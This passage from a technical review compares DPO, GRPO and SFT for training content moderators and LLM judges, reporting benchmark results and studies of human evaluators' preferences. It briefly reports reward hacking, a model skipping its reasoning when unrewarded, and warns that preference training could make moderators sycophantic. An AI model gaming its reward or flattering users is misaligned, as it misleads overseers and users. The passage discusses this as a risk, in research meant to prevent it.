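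A model can apply a written policy without writing out its reasoning or being trained by reinforcement learning. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model that outputs only a 0 or a 1. They wrote strict and lenient versions of policies on subjects such as hate speech and harassment, so that the same post had different correct labels under different policies. A model can't get both labels right from a general sense of what is offensive, so it has to use the policy. CoPE's F1 on hate speech was 91%, compared with 87% for GPT-4o. The gap was larger on harassment, 73% to 30%, because GPT-4o caught only 17% of the violations.

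Their method requires policies clear enough that independent readers reach at least about 90% agreement on verdicts, measured by F1. The researchers rewrote each policy until an automated labelling tool gave nearly the same verdicts under two different wordings. This removes many of the hard cases that Huang worries about, so CoPE's scores measure how well it follows clear rules and are weak evidence of how well it follows vague ones.

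In *PAM*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues (2025) argue that most platforms don't need a model that reads the policy for every decision, because their policies rarely change. PAM turns each written rule into training data. Language models write prompts, along with answers that follow or break the rule, and other models score those answers from 1 to 5. A small filter learns to predict the scores. It runs 5 to 100 times faster than policy-reading models, and on four test policies it agreed with human annotators about as much as they agreed with each other.

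### When the policy changes

Suppose a stored preference pair favours "Remove: this insults people who believe the study" over "Keep: this only criticises a study", and the site then decides to allow insults that aren't aimed at a particular user. If the pair's prompt contains only the comment, training on it now teaches the wrong rule. Including the old policy in the prompt keeps the pair correct, because the comment did break that policy. A developer could also add a second pair with the new policy and the opposite verdict, giving the model the kind of contradiction that CoPE learned from.

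Labels also go out of date when the policy changes, so GRPO doesn't avoid the problem. But it is easier to update, because the developer only has to change the labels and the model writes new reasoning during training. Pairs built from labels need new explanations as well as new labels, since the old explanations cite a rule that no longer exists. Evaluators' choices are the hardest to replace, because nobody can tell from the old votes what those people would choose under the new policy.

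| What the developer has | Ways to use it | After a policy change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | SFT, GRPO, or DPO on label-built pairs | Relabel affected comments and retrain |
| A written policy | Give it to a policy-reading model | Edit the policy and test it |
| | Generate training data for a filter, as PAM does | Generate new data and retrain |
| People's choices between outputs | DPO, or reinforcement learning with a reward model | Ask people to choose again |

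The second row is cheap only because another developer has already trained the policy-reading model, usually on many correct verdicts.

Some researchers have tried to continue GRPO training without labels by rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority verdict. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), adding this stage raised macro-F1 by 1.5 points on Arabic propaganda memes but lowered it by 1.0 on hateful memes. The method reinforces mistakes when the majority verdict is wrong.

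### DPO and GRPO on the same data

Few studies directly compare DPO and GRPO on moderation data. Mei and colleagues trained models on hateful memes with each method, starting from the same kind of SFT. On the HatefulMemes dataset, the 3-billion-parameter model reached a macro-F1 of 63.4% with GRPO and 59.6% with DPO. GRPO also scored higher on most of their other measures. With the 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO reached 74.5%, about a point above DPO but no better than SFT on labels alone, so its lead over DPO doesn't show that GRPO was needed.

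The evidence for text is less direct. *Extreme Speech Classification in the Era of LLMs* (2025) reports that DPO gave Llama 3.1 8B no benefit over SFT, with a macro-F1 of 68.4% for DPO and 69.5% for SFT. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, which didn't include moderation, DPO was slightly more accurate than reinforcement learning. GRPO is probably the better choice for verdicts when a developer has reliable labels and plenty of computing power, but no experiment has settled this for ordinary comments.

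GRPO takes more compute than DPO because the model has to keep writing new outputs during training. With Meta's 661 examples and 64 outputs per group, the model writes about 42,000 outputs in each pass over the data. A program can check that many verdicts against labels almost instantly.

Replies to angry users have no correct label, and it would be impractical for people to read 42,000 of them for every pass. GRPO therefore needs a reward model or a judge model to score the replies instead, and training can exploit anything that model doesn't score, just as Meta's model learned to skip its reasoning when the reward didn't depend on it. DPO can learn directly from a few thousand choices that people have already made.

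## Language models trained with DPO to judge other answers

Developers who use GRPO to train a model to write replies need another model to score those replies, and they can train that judge with DPO. A judge model reads a prompt with one or two answers and gives a verdict, often with a written critique. This resembles moderation, since the judge applies written criteria to somebody else's text and may have to justify the result. Researchers have studied judging more than moderation because developers of chat models constantly need to compare answers and can't ask people every time.

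### Three kinds of preference pair

The largest experiment comes from Salesforce. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, trained judges with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters on 680,000 preference pairs. The judges learned to rate an answer from 1 to 5, pick the better of two answers, and decide whether an answer meets a requirement. They also learned a fourth task, response deduction, which is used only to help training. In this task, the judge reads an evaluation and tries to reconstruct the answers it describes.

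The correct verdicts came from 22 existing datasets, 17 of them annotated by people. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 20 evaluations of each example, and the researchers sorted these by whether the verdict matched the annotation. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. Answer A is "Canberra", answer B is "Sydney, a harbour city of five million", and the annotator chose A. That example could yield three pairs:

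| Kind of pair | Share of data | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique and verdict | 70% | "B names the largest city, not the capital. Result: A" | "B gives more detail. Result: B" |
| Verdict only | 15% | "A" | "B" |
| Response deduction | 15% | The two original answers | A weaker model's guess at them, such as "Canberra" and "Melbourne" |

In a long critique, only a few tokens determine the verdict, and the rest dilute the training signal. The verdict-only pairs address this problem. The first two kinds of pairs are built from labels, many of which record a person's choice between two answers, so evaluators' preferences enter the training indirectly.

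### What DPO added to supervised training

Wang and colleagues tested the judges on 13 benchmarks: seven that compare two answers, four that rate single answers and two that ask yes-or-no questions about an answer. For ratings, the measure is the correlation with reference ratings, where 1 is perfect. These are the averages:

| Judge | Comparisons | Ratings | Yes-or-no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | 84.3% | 0.76 | 85.6% |
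| 12B | 81.5% | 0.70 | 84.1% |
| 8B | 80.9% | 0.68 | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o | 76.8% | 0.75 | 85.5% |

The judges clearly beat GPT-4o only at comparing answers. They did no better on yes-or-no questions, the task most like moderation. In the preprint's abstract, Wang and colleagues say their judge had the best result on 10 of the 13 benchmarks, but the published tables don't support this, since the 70B model came first on only two of the seven comparison benchmarks. For six of those seven, the researchers ran each test with the answers in both orders and reported the better run, so the comparison scores are somewhat inflated for every model.

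The ablation used the 8B model:

| Training | Comparisons | Ratings | Yes-or-no |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B) | 71.3% | 0.55 | 82.4% |
| SFT only | 73.2% | 0.66 | 82.8% |
| SFT and DPO, without verdict-only pairs | 76.3% | 0.68 | 84.3% |
| SFT and DPO, without response deduction | 80.3% | 0.70 | 84.8% |
| SFT and DPO, all pairs | 80.9% | 0.68 | 85.4% |

Adding DPO to SFT raised accuracy by 7.7 points on comparisons and 2.6 points on yes-or-no questions. The yes-or-no gain is more relevant to moderation, and it is closer to the gains from DPO in GuardReasoner and DT-Guard.

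Pairs of verdicts without explanations made up only 15% of the data, but leaving them out lowered the judge's score on comparisons by 4.6 points, even though the judge wrote critiques during the test. GuardReasoner and SMARTER used only pairs with explanations. A moderator's developer could easily try adding pairs in which a bare "remove" is preferred to a bare "keep".

The source of the rejected critiques also mattered. The researchers trained an earlier version of the 8B judge with rejected critiques from either the same 70B model that wrote the preferred ones or a weaker 8B model. The judge scored 1.3 points higher on comparisons when they came from the 70B model, presumably because its bad critiques are harder to tell from good ones.

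A general judge can also be a good starting point for a specialised one. Wang and colleagues trained their 8B judge further on 12,500 pairs about whether answers were faithful to supplied documents. With β at 0.01, it scored 55.6% on a benchmark of such judgements, while an ordinary Llama model given the same training scored 45.2%. The specialised judge lost little of its general ability. A platform with a few thousand decisions of its own might also benefit from starting with a judge or guard model rather than a chat assistant, though no study covered here has tested this with moderation data.

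### Con-J: from people's choices to written judgements

Con-J comes closer to learning directly from evaluators. In *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) started with about 220,000 pairs of answers from a commercial company, covering creative writing, mathematics and programming. One person chose the better answer in each pair and a second person checked the choice, but neither wrote down a reason.

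Ye and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judge each pair of answers eight times, giving a short rationale and then a verdict. Judgements that agreed with the person's choice became preferred examples, and those that disagreed or reached no clear verdict became rejected ones. This method yields no training pairs when all eight attempts reach the same verdict, so they also told the model which answer was better and had it write a judgement to match, once using the person's actual choice and once using the opposite. SMARTER gets explanations for wrong labels in much the same way.

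The natural rival is a scalar reward model, which learns from the same choices but outputs only a score. These are the shares of held-out choices that each model predicted correctly:

| Model | Creative writing | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| SFT on correct judgements | 54.6% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o | 55.6% | 74.8% | 68.1% |
| Scalar reward model | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.4% |
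| Con-J without the told-in-advance judgements | 61.3% | 77.4% | 68.2% |
| Con-J | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |

Creative writing is the most encouraging case for training on evaluators' preferences. Neither the untrained model nor GPT-4o did much better than chance at predicting which text people would prefer, but a small model trained on people's choices was right 72% of the time. So the choices contained a good deal of information that the models hadn't learned elsewhere.

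Most of that improvement doesn't depend on DPO, however, because the scalar model achieved nearly all of it when trained on the same choices. Con-J's lead was statistically significant only for creative writing. An earlier version of the paper, *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024), reported the same figures and called the two models "comparable", which seems fairer than the published claim that Con-J outperforms the scalar model.

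The weak result for SFT also calls for caution, because the model was trained to imitate correct judgements it had written itself, which already resembled its usual output. Mei and colleagues found that SFT on labels alone worked better than SFT on explanations for hateful memes, so SFT on the choices alone would have been a stronger baseline for DPO.

Ye and colleagues trained another version on a public dataset and tested it on safety preferences. Accuracy rose from 73.6% to 88.0% on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of judges, but only from 67.2% to 68.4% on PKU-SafeRLHF, another set of comparisons involving harmful answers.

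### Biased data and mismatched reasons

People's choices contain accidental patterns. If the better answer is usually longer, a judge can do well in training just by picking the longer one. Ye and colleagues tested this with mathematics problems, each with one right and one wrong answer. In some of the training pairs, they padded the right answer with text that added no information. They then tested the judges on pairs in which the wrong answer was padded. They repeated the experiment with formal and informal formatting.

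Con-J resisted the formatting and length biases better than the scalar model did, partly because it wrote rationales. A version that gave only verdicts fell significantly behind once more than about a fifth of the training pairs had the formatting bias, or a third had the length bias. When all the training pairs had padding, the bias did a lot of harm even with rationales. On ordinary test pairs whose right answer happened to be shorter, Con-J got 58.7% right, compared with 47.1% for the version without rationales.

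Some of Con-J's resistance came from what the model could do before training. With a third of the training pairs biased by formatting, the untrained model was right on 85.6% of the cases where Con-J beat the scalar model, but on only 49.8% of those where the scalar model won. Con-J had kept some of its original judgement, which helps when that judgement is sound and the training data are wrong, but may hurt when people really hold different values. Ye and colleagues leave that difficulty for later work. Such a moderator might keep applying its original standards of politeness on a forum that tolerates rough insults among friends.

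The rationales became more accurate with training, but they also matched the verdicts less often. In one problem about soldiers finishing a 2,000-metre line, the first answer contained a subtraction error. Con-J's rationale described that answer as "straightforward and accurate", but its verdict correctly favoured the other one. This can happen because the preference pairs, like GuardReasoner's, reward a correct verdict regardless of the rationale. On the mathematics test, Con-J's verdicts were right 85.0% of the time overall but only 59.9% of the time when the rationale didn't clearly support them. A platform could use such mismatches to decide which verdicts a person should check, and they might be more informative than the model's stated confidence.

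### The implicit reward as a judge

DPO offers another way to get a judge, without written judgements. A chat model trained with DPO assigns every answer an implicit reward, based on how much more probable the answer has become since training began. To compare two answers, a developer runs both through the trained model and the reference model and picks the one with the higher implicit reward. The answers can come from any source, including people.

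A DPO-trained judge can favour long answers simply because they contain more tokens over which changes in log-probability add up. Suppose β is 0.1 and two moderators have written replies to the same angry user. Training raised the log-probability of a 50-token reply by 10 and that of a 10-token reply by 4. The implicit rewards are therefore 1.0 and 0.4, which gives the longer reply a 65% predicted chance of being preferred. But the average increase per token is 0.2 for the long reply and 0.4 for the short one, so dividing by length reverses the ranking.

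This method takes little compute because it generates no text, but it gives no reason for its choice. Chen and colleagues found that it recognises ties poorly, so a moderator could not rely on it to notice when two replies are equally acceptable.

In theory, a DPO model's implicit reward can represent the same preferences as an explicit reward model, but the two can still behave differently on answers unlike those in training. At the end of the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues left open how well the implicit reward works on such answers. They also asked whether a DPO model could usefully label new prompts for its own further training. This too depends on how well the reward works on unfamiliar answers, because any errors in it would become training data.

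The evidence is too thin to say whether a DPO model's implicit reward or a separate reward model is the better judge in general. One reason to be cautious about the implicit reward is that a DPO model must use the same parameters to write good answers and to rank them, whereas a reward model only has to rank them. Developers' habits are weak evidence for the same caution. When Wang and colleagues compared their judges with the main types of model on RewardBench, they listed two kinds of explicit reward model and judges that write verdicts, but no implicit rewards. A developer with a DPO model can test this by training a reward model on the same pairs and trying both on comparisons from a different forum.

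### Position, length and a teacher's taste

A judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first. Researchers detect this by swapping the answers and counting how often the judge still picks the same one. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B did so 71.9% of the time on average, compared with 79.6% for GPT-4o and 89.0% for their trained 8B judge. Balanced training data probably helped, since the better answer appeared equally often in each position. The harder rejected critiques also helped, raising consistency from 80.7% to 85.9% in the earlier version.

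Training also reduced the preference for length. On 17 pairs designed to test this bias, each with a longer but worse answer, Llama chose correctly 10 times and the trained judge 15 times. Adding warnings about these biases to the untrained model's prompt did not make it perform as well as the trained judge.

Training did not fix one failure on the same benchmark. In some cases, a user asks for a summary of an article but forgets to attach it, and the better answer asks for the article instead of inventing one. The 70B judge preferred the better answer in only 5 of 13 such cases. The trained 8B judge got 7 right, two fewer than Llama had before training. This failure could matter in moderation, where a comment often makes sense only with the thread above it and a moderator should notice when that thread is missing.

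Biases can also come from the model that supplies the training data. Wang and colleagues used a Llama teacher model to write the critiques but relied on existing annotations to decide which verdicts were right. This filters out the teacher's wrong verdicts, but not its tendency to favor certain kinds of reasons. Their 70B judge's ratings correlated at 0.81 with GPT-4's but only 0.65 with people's on the same benchmark. GPT-4o showed exactly the same difference, so part of it may be noise in the human ratings. Still, a developer who tests a judge only against another model's ratings will tend to overestimate how well it agrees with people.

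### FairJudge and the move to reinforcement learning

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, trained a judge directly against these biases. They started with SFT on judgements that followed a written rubric. For the DPO stage, they altered features that shouldn't affect a verdict, such as the order, length and formatting of the answers. A stronger judge supplied the preferred judgement in each pair, and the current or a weaker judge supplied the rejected one. They then used GRPO to make the judge's scores for single answers consistent with its comparisons between answers. Without such training, a judge may score one answer 8 and the other 6, then call them equally good when comparing them, as DeepSeek-V3 did in one of the paper's examples.

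These are the results for the 8B model on a test set annotated by people, where each verdict is "A", "B" or "tie":

| Version | Agreement with people | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.6% | 54.1% |
| Without SFT | 74.1% | 68.7% |
| Without DPO | 75.7% | 70.1% |
| Without GRPO | 74.5% | 69.5% |
| All three stages | 76.8% | 72.2% |

Every stage helped, and leaving out DPO lowered results the least on this test. On FairJudge's own benchmark, it lowered macro-F1 by 8 points, but that benchmark came from the same process as the training data. Yang and colleagues don't report how often verdicts changed when they swapped or lengthened the answers, so it's unclear how the DPO stage affected the biases it targets. Agreement between scores and comparisons rose from 60.6% to 65.5%, but they still contradicted each other in about a third of cases.

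If the stronger judge used as the teacher is biased, the DPO stage can also easily pass that bias on, because the preference pairs present it as the preferred behaviour. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping only the teacher's judgements that match a person's choice and stay the same when the order of the answers is swapped.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* that rewarding correct verdicts through reinforcement learning had become the dominant way to train judges by September 2026. They argue that this works well for mathematics and programming, where the criterion is clear, but less well for subjective comparisons, because the verdict often depends on which criterion the judge chooses and a single reward at the end gives every word in the judgement the same credit.

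Their alternative uses the sentence or two in which annotators explained their choices. The model first writes a judgement without seeing the explanation. The same model then reads the explanation and, at each point in that judgement, assigns new probabilities to the next word. Training moves the original probabilities towards the new ones. In a sample of judgements, the words that named or defined criteria made up 17% of the text but carried 44% of this training signal. The method leaves out the points where the explanation makes the model much more certain of its next word, because Hong and colleagues think those mostly teach it to repeat particular phrases.

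On the subjective categories tested, the resulting judges were 2 to 9 percentage points more accurate than judges trained by reinforcement learning on verdicts alone, and they were about as accurate on the objective ones. Hard moderation cases are similar to the subjective categories, since two people may agree that "Only an idiot would believe that study" is rude but disagree about whether to ask who it insults or whether it adds to the discussion. A platform that collects evaluators' choices should therefore ask for a short reason too. Con-J shows that a judge can learn without evaluators' reasons, but they are much harder to collect afterwards.

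### From comparing answers to moderating comments

The methods for building preference pairs should carry over to moderation fairly well, since GuardReasoner and SMARTER already use versions of them. The bias checks need some changes. A moderator usually reads one comment at a time, so there are no answers to swap, but its developer can reorder the rules or the possible verdicts in the prompt. The developer could also add harmless sentences to an insulting comment to test whether the moderator is more likely to miss the insult when the comment is longer.

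Accuracy at comparing answers carries over less well to moderation. A judge may reliably pick the ruder of two comments when both are acceptable or both break the rule, so its choice doesn't show whether either should be removed. A scalar reward model trained on comparisons has the same limitation. Its choices depend only on differences between scores, so the scores contain no natural cut-off between "keep" and "remove". Someone has to set that cut-off using comments that people have judged against the rule.

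Rules also affect the verdict more in moderation than a rubric does in most tests of judges. Wang and colleagues found that their 8B judge scored about 81% with each of three prompts. That stability is useful, but with all three the judge had to look for much the same thing, a better answer to the user's request. These prompts didn't test whether the judge would reverse its verdict when the policy was reversed, as CoPE's strict and lenient policies require.

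Violations are also rare, whereas Wang and colleagues balanced their training labels, and in a comparison the better answer is equally likely to be A or B. Suppose 2% of a site's comments break the rules, and a judge correctly classifies 85% of violations and 85% of acceptable comments, close to the average yes-or-no accuracy of their models. Out of 10,000 comments, it would catch 170 of the 200 violations but wrongly flag 1,470 acceptable comments, so only about one flag in ten would be correct.

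Finally, some moderation errors are worse than others. When a judge compares two answers, wrongly choosing A is no worse than wrongly choosing B, but missing a threat can be far worse than hiding a joke for an hour. If a platform considers a missed threat 20 times as bad as a wrongful removal, it should remove a comment whenever the chance that it is a threat exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. That rule requires well-calibrated probabilities, and DPO's were less reliable than SFT's in the experiment by Xie and colleagues. Con-J and the Salesforce judges learned from pairs in which all wrong verdicts counted alike, so a moderator built like them would need its threshold set separately, on the same mix of comments that the site receives.

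## What human evaluators prefer in a moderator's replies

Before DPO can train a moderator to write replies, people have to judge which replies are good. Two studies collected judgements close to what DPO would need, though neither reports training a moderator with it. Cho and colleagues had people argue with moderator bots and then rate them. *It Is Not Only the Negative that Deserves Attention!* (Jundi, Vecchi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional moderators' replies with a language model's.

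### Arguing with a moderator bot

Cho and colleagues used 20 heated threads from Reddit communities about news, technology and science. In each thread, a paid crowdworker played a user whose comment Reddit had marked as controversial. A bot replied to that comment as the moderator, and the two took turns until each had written three messages. The researchers encouraged crowdworkers to imitate the user's attitude, including obscenities, and told them that the moderator could be a bot or a person.

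Afterwards, the crowdworkers answered four questions, each on a scale from 0 to 4, about the moderator's specificity and fairness and its effect on their own cooperation and respect. Twenty-eight crowdworkers took part, and each of the five bots received about 36 ratings instead of the planned 60.

Two of the bots used Cosmo-XL, a dialogue model trained to encourage considerate behaviour. The other three used GPT-4 with different prompts. One prompt simply told it to moderate, one promoted nonviolent communication, and one used Socratic questioning, a technique from cognitive behavioural therapy. These models are long out of date, so their ranking is mostly of historical interest. The GPT-4 bots clearly beat the Cosmo-XL bots, and the Socratic bot had the highest average score on every question. The researchers had put the most work into the Socratic prompt, which may explain some of its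 lead.

Cho and colleagues concluded that the GPT-4 bots could give specific and fair feedback but struggled to make users more cooperative or respectful. The Socratic bot's lead on specificity and fairness was statistically significant against every other bot, but its lead on cooperation and respect was not significant against all of them.

### Moderated users and observers

Four other crowdworkers then read each finished conversation as observers and answered the same questions. They rated the GPT-4 bots about the same as the moderated people had for specificity and fairness, but significantly lower for their effect on cooperation and respect. Observers rated the Cosmo-XL bots higher than the moderated people had, so the differences between the bots shrank.

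Cho and colleagues infer that moderated users felt an influence that did not show in what they wrote. On this view, observers' ratings are easier to collect but can't measure how well a moderator works. That may be right, but the moderated users could also be less reliable than the observers. They were paid to play someone else, and some may have said out of politeness that the moderator made them more respectful. Others may have stayed stubborn only because the role called for it.

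The researchers defend role-play partly by citing the Stanford prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners. This is weak support, because critics have since raised serious doubts about the experiment. Measuring behaviour directly would be a better check, for example by counting insults in the messages people wrote after the moderator's first reply.

Crowdworkers who liked the moderated user they were playing also reported larger effects on their cooperation and respect, with a rank correlation of 0.37 for each. Among observers, the correlations were 0.39 for cooperation and 0.43 for respect. Liking the character had almost no relationship with ratings of specificity and fairness.

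Comparing replies directly would remove much of this problem. If one evaluator compares two replies to the same comment, their sympathy for the commenter affects both judgements equally and largely cancels out, as the normalising term does in DPO's derivation. But this study's data don't have that form. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and conversations diverge after the moderator's first message, so only the first messages respond to the same prompt.

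The five bots received about 180 ratings from moderated users, or nine per thread. A developer could pair the opening messages of highly rated and poorly rated conversations, but the clearest differences would be between GPT-4 and Cosmo-XL. Training on those pairs would mostly teach a model to sound like GPT-4. KTO, which doesn't need pairs, would suit these data better.

### Whose ratings should train a moderator

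The moderated user is the only person who knows whether a reply made them reconsider, but they have a stake in the outcome. Someone who has written "Only an idiot would believe that study" may well prefer a reply that praises their scepticism to one that asks them to apologise. Training on such choices could make a moderator sycophantic. Observers have less at stake, and on a public forum they far outnumber the people moderators address. However, they may enjoy seeing a rude user scolded, even if it makes that user angrier.

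When developers let a model choose the preferred reply, its choices probably reflect observers' views more closely than those of moderated users. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the survey questions, and on all four its ratings correlated slightly better with those of observers than with those of moderated users. On respect, the correlations were only 0.40 with observers and 0.37 with moderated users.

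The other people in a discussion experience the moderation without being its target, which may make them a good compromise as evaluators, but *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution. Its 879 participants met online in groups of three and had five minutes to discuss how to divide a donation among three charities. In the larger of its two studies, every group had one discussion without a facilitator, one with a model that summarised the conversation, and one with a model that looked for problems such as agreeing too soon.

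Participants preferred having a facilitator, although it did not significantly increase agreement. Groups usually agreed closely without one, so there was little room for improvement. Many participants said the facilitator made the discussion more inclusive, but the number of messages varied between group members about as much as it did without one. The facilitators also affected how participants allocated the money. With the problem-spotting model, participants gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than they did without a facilitator.

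Parisi and colleagues warn that preference data can reward facilitators that feel effective but don't improve the outcome. DPO would have this problem too, because it trains only on which replies evaluators chose.

Experience also shapes what people prefer. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, a 2025 experiment on group decisions, some groups had a language model as facilitator and others had a human. The groups with the model rated their facilitator higher for drawing out information and summarising. But participants tended to prefer whichever kind of facilitation they had just had, including none. Developers should therefore collect choices from people who have tried the alternatives.

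No single group can judge everything that matters in a reply. A developer could check whether a reply is fair by asking both the moderated user and the person they insulted, and keeping only the pairs of replies on which the two agree. Professional moderators are better placed to judge whether the reply explains the rule correctly. The best way to measure the effect on behaviour is to look at what the user posts next, as Zhou and colleagues did for Reddit's removal notices. For tone, ordinary readers' preferences are probably the best evidence available.

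### High scores but even choices

Jundi and colleagues used comments from Regulation Room, a website where Americans discussed proposed federal rules with help from professional moderators. They left out replies that dealt with bad behaviour, so the study covers replies that help users improve their comments or draw other people into the discussion. They gave Llama 3 70B instructions based on professional guidelines and had it reply to 100 comments that the moderators had also answered.

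Five crowdworkers rated each reply. These are the average ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

| Property | Professional | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Fits the comment | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Makes clear what to do | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Addresses problems in the comment | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Neutral | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Curious | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Encouraging | 0.72 | 0.84 |
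| Broadens the discussion | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The generated replies also seemed slightly less biased. But when evaluators saw both replies side by side, they chose the professional one 43% of the time and the generated one 41%. They called both good in 15% of cases and both bad in 1%.

The generated reply won only 49% of the comparisons in which evaluators picked a winner, which is less than its overall ratings would suggest. If the ratings of the two replies were independent and roughly normally distributed, with the averages and spreads that Jundi and colleagues report, the generated reply would have the higher rating about 69% of the time.

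One likely reason is that nobody in the rating study scored both replies to the same comment. A courteous reply can look good on its own, and a reader may not notice that its question is vague until they see a sharper one next to it. The comparisons also came from a smaller group of evaluators, whose tastes may have differed.

Developers often build preference pairs from scores, as the Apertus developers did with a judge model. Pairs built from these ratings would mostly teach a moderator to write like Llama, while pairs taken from the direct choices would favour neither style. DPO cannot correct this bias towards one style, so developers should collect direct choices if people are going to read the replies anyway.

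### How much the evaluators disagreed

Jundi and colleagues reduced each rating to above or below the midpoint, then measured agreement between evaluators with Krippendorff's alpha. For the overall ratings, alpha was only 0.159, so evaluators disagreed about which side a reply belonged on 84% as often as they would have by chance. Alpha was 0.125 for the professional replies and 0.056 for what appear to be the generated ones. For the other rated properties, it ranged from 0.013 to 0.094.

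Evaluators can agree about most replies even when alpha is low. Suppose 90% of the ratings for generated replies were above the midpoint. Two ratings drawn at random would then fall on different sides of it 18% of the time, and an alpha of 0.056 would mean that evaluators rating the same reply disagreed 17% of the time. They would agree that most replies were acceptable but hardly agree on which ones weren't. That is a problem for DPO, which has to learn what makes one reply better than another.

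These figures come from the ratings, and the paper doesn't report alpha for the direct choices. People may agree more when they compare two replies than when they score one, but this hasn't been shown for moderation.

Jundi and colleagues also tried to predict each evaluator's ratings by giving Llama 3 8B the person's answers to a short questionnaire about what they valued in online discussions and moderators. The model's predictions were off by 0.19 on average. This is a modest success, because the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.25, so always guessing the average rating would have been off by at most 0.25 on average. Still, it suggests that some of the disagreement reflects stable differences in what people want, which a developer could model instead of treating as noise.

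### What DPO would learn from the choices

Three evaluators compared each of the 100 pairs of replies, so the percentages correspond to 129 votes for the professional reply, 123 for the generated one, 45 for both and 3 for neither. Ordinary DPO can't use the 48 ties, which leaves 252 votes. The log-odds in favour of the professional replies are log(129/123), or about 0.05, compared with 1.39 in the earlier example, where 80% of evaluators wanted to remove a comment.

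Suppose a model could write in only two styles, professional and generated, and used each half the time before training. With β at 0.1, the optimal DPO model would use the professional style 62% of the time. But 252 votes are too few to measure such a small preference. The 95% confidence interval for the log-odds runs from −0.20 to 0.29, and because a low β magnifies sampling error along with the preference, that would put the optimum anywhere from 12% to 95%.

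The paper describes the professional replies as slightly but significantly preferred (p = 0.03), but doesn't name the test. The vote counts, 129 to 123, don't support the claim of significance. An exact two-sided binomial test gives p = 0.75, which means that if each vote were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 75% of the time. The split would have to be about 144 to 108 for p to be near 0.03.

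The binomial test assumes that the votes are independent, but a few people cast all of them, and each pair received three votes. A test that accounted for this could give a different result, though such a correction usually makes a small difference look less certain. The safest conclusion is that evaluators had no clear overall preference.

Jundi and colleagues had also discarded the votes of one evaluator, who chose the generated reply 98 times out of 100. They suspected that this person was reacting to surface features. They had randomised the order of the choices, so always picking the same position can't explain the result. Including this one evaluator's votes would bring the total to 221 to 129 in favour of the generated replies, and the optimal model in the two-style example would then use the generated style 99.5% of the time.

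Real replies differ in more than style, so the votes may still be useful even if the total is even. Evaluators may have agreed that the professional reply was better for some comments and the generated reply for others, in which case DPO could learn what made the better reply better. Or evaluators may have had firm but opposite tastes, which DPO would pool, with the problems described earlier. One of the remaining evaluators also strongly preferred the generated replies, which is some evidence for differing tastes.

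The individual votes would help to distinguish these explanations, but there are only three per pair. If every vote were a coin toss, a quarter of the pairs with three decisive votes would still be unanimous, and DPO would train the model on that agreement as if it were real. A developer with money for 300 votes might learn more by collecting ten votes on each of 30 pairs to see whether people agree before paying for a larger dataset.

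### Length and polish

The generated replies were also longer, averaging 361 compared with 263 for the professional ones. These figures are presumably in characters, because the prompt asked for about 60 words. Jundi and colleagues suspect the extra length made the replies seem more detailed and raised their scores. Their prompt set that length, so a different instruction might have narrowed the gap.

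The prompt probably also helped because its instructions to welcome users, thank them, ask questions and stay neutral came from the same professional guidelines as the evaluators' criteria. The model was in effect instructed to show the qualities being scored. The professionals had similar guidelines, but they were trying to run a discussion and had no reason to show every quality in every reply.

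The lowest-rated professional reply shows a drawback of these preferences. A user had claimed that anxious parents imagine most food allergies and asked whether anyone had ever died of one on a plane. The moderator answered in one sentence that any data about how common or severe peanut allergies are would be useful to the Department of Transportation. Evaluators rated the reply 0.2 on average. It is curt, but it asks for the kind of evidence the department needed.

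The lowest-rated generated reply, which scored 0.5, was to a Reddit user who had worked out what *Game of Thrones* would cost if viewers paid per episode. It included a question about why people might pirate the series instead of paying. Jundi and colleagues thought the question lacked common sense, but evaluators still gave the reply 0.75 for encouragement. Politeness seems to have kept the generated replies from scoring very low.

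The researchers offer correlations as further evidence that evaluators rewarded form over content. The correlation between a reply's overall score and how well it addressed problems in the comment was 0.72 for professional replies and 0.57 for generated ones. However, the correlations with curiosity, clarity and encouragement were also higher for professional replies. The generated replies' scores varied less, which tends to lower all their correlations, so this evidence doesn't show that evaluators judged them more superficially.

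Parisi and colleagues found a similar pattern with length. In their smaller study, participants liked Claude 4.5 Haiku least as a facilitator. It wrote an average of 226 words per discussion, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 539 and GPT-5 mini wrote 579. But the three models differ in many other ways, and people in the larger study complained about interruptions and long messages. Length probably helps up to a point that depends on the setting. For example, replies can be longer in a written forum than in a five-minute chat.

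A developer can test whether evaluators favor longer replies by padding one reply in a pair, much as Ye and colleagues did to test their judge models, and checking whether the evaluators' choices change. Dividing DPO's log-ratios by length, as the Apertus developers did, stops long answers from dominating the loss, but the model will still learn that longer is better if evaluators choose the longer reply most of the time.

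A preference for polish is harder to dismiss as a bias because tone affects how users react to a moderator, a point Jundi and colleagues also make. A useful pair would contain two equally courteous replies, one with a better question, so that the choice depends on the question.

### Training on professional replies

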